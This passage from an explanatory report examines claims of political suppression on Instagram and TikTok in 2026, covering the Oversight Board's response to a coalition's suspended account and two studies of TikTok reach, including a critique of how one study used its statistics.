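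The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation, responded on October 20. Its co-chairs issued a statement about the account rather than a ruling on particular posts. They said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. They also asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta require human review before it acts against important civic groups. In the same statement, they criticised restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election.

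While the page was down, nobody on Instagram could see the coalition's own posts, but other people's posts about the events could still circulate. At 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, many people on the East Coast had presumably already left for an event, but it was only 10:30 a.m. in California. The coalition may therefore have lost more livestream viewers than marchers to the suspension, but no one appears to have measured either loss.

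The coalition also asked why the hashtag #NoKings had stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. If Meta limited the hashtag separately, people whose accounts were working normally would also have been affected. Hourly views of their posts, split by source, would show whether they were.

### TikTok after its change of ownership

Similar complaints about TikTok began in the United States within days of January 22, 2026, when a joint venture led by US investors took over the app there. Users said they could not post videos criticising Trump or ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, or that such videos got no views. Many suspected the new owners, but TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre.

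Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other researchers tested these claims in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They counted public posts containing political terms such as "ice", "trump", "epstein" and "alex pretti", the name of a protester shot in Minneapolis. For a non-political comparison, which the studies of Meta lacked, they also counted posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on January 25, three days after the takeover, but posts about ICE and the shootings recovered within about 24 hours. Total views also fell sharply and then began to recover for both political and non-political terms.

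This fits a general breakdown much better than political censorship. Reason (2026) noted that several posts by the NFL, the American football league, had also shown zero views. But Guinaudeau and colleagues could not rule out that TikTok had limited a small number of posts, or that it had limited anti-Trump posts and pro-Trump posts containing the same words had replaced them. A search for "ice" may also pick up posts about skating and cold drinks, which would make it harder to notice missing posts about immigration raids. The researchers could not see people's For You feeds or private messages, and some users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages.

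Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for a more lasting bias. Every hour from April 3 to 28, 2026, they recorded the public counts on 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They measured each video's views per 1,000 followers.

Ibrahim and Girmay found no difference in reach between the sides when they gave each account a single value. When they instead treated every hourly reading as separate evidence, the difference appeared overwhelming. For Israel and Palestine, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But repeated readings of the same video are not independent evidence. When they shuffled the accounts between the sides at random, which removed any real difference, the hourly method still produced a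 significant result 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the account-level method.

Views per 1,000 followers can also make large accounts look suppressed, because on TikTok an account with ten times the followers does not usually get ten times the views. The typical pro-Palestinian account in the study had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one.

Ibrahim and Girmay slightly overstate their result when they conclude that there was no moderate or large suppression. If every pro-Trump account were paired with every anti-Trump account, the pro-Trump account would have the higher reach in about 54% of pairs, close to an even split. But the margin of error extends to about 75%, so Trump's critics could have been at a fairly large disadvantage. A smaller disadvantage for his supporters is also possible.

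Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos also got more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing videos. Ibrahim and Girmay think keener audiences explain this better than suppression does. However, one might expect a recommender that rewards engagement to give such videos more reach, which they did not get. The researchers accept that the higher engagement does not rule out a penalty.

The researchers had only 11 accounts with relevant videos about immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the January complaints, and considered that too few to draw any conclusion. Their data also begin more than two months after the takeover, so they could not tell from the data whether TikTok treated any of these accounts differently under its previous owners.
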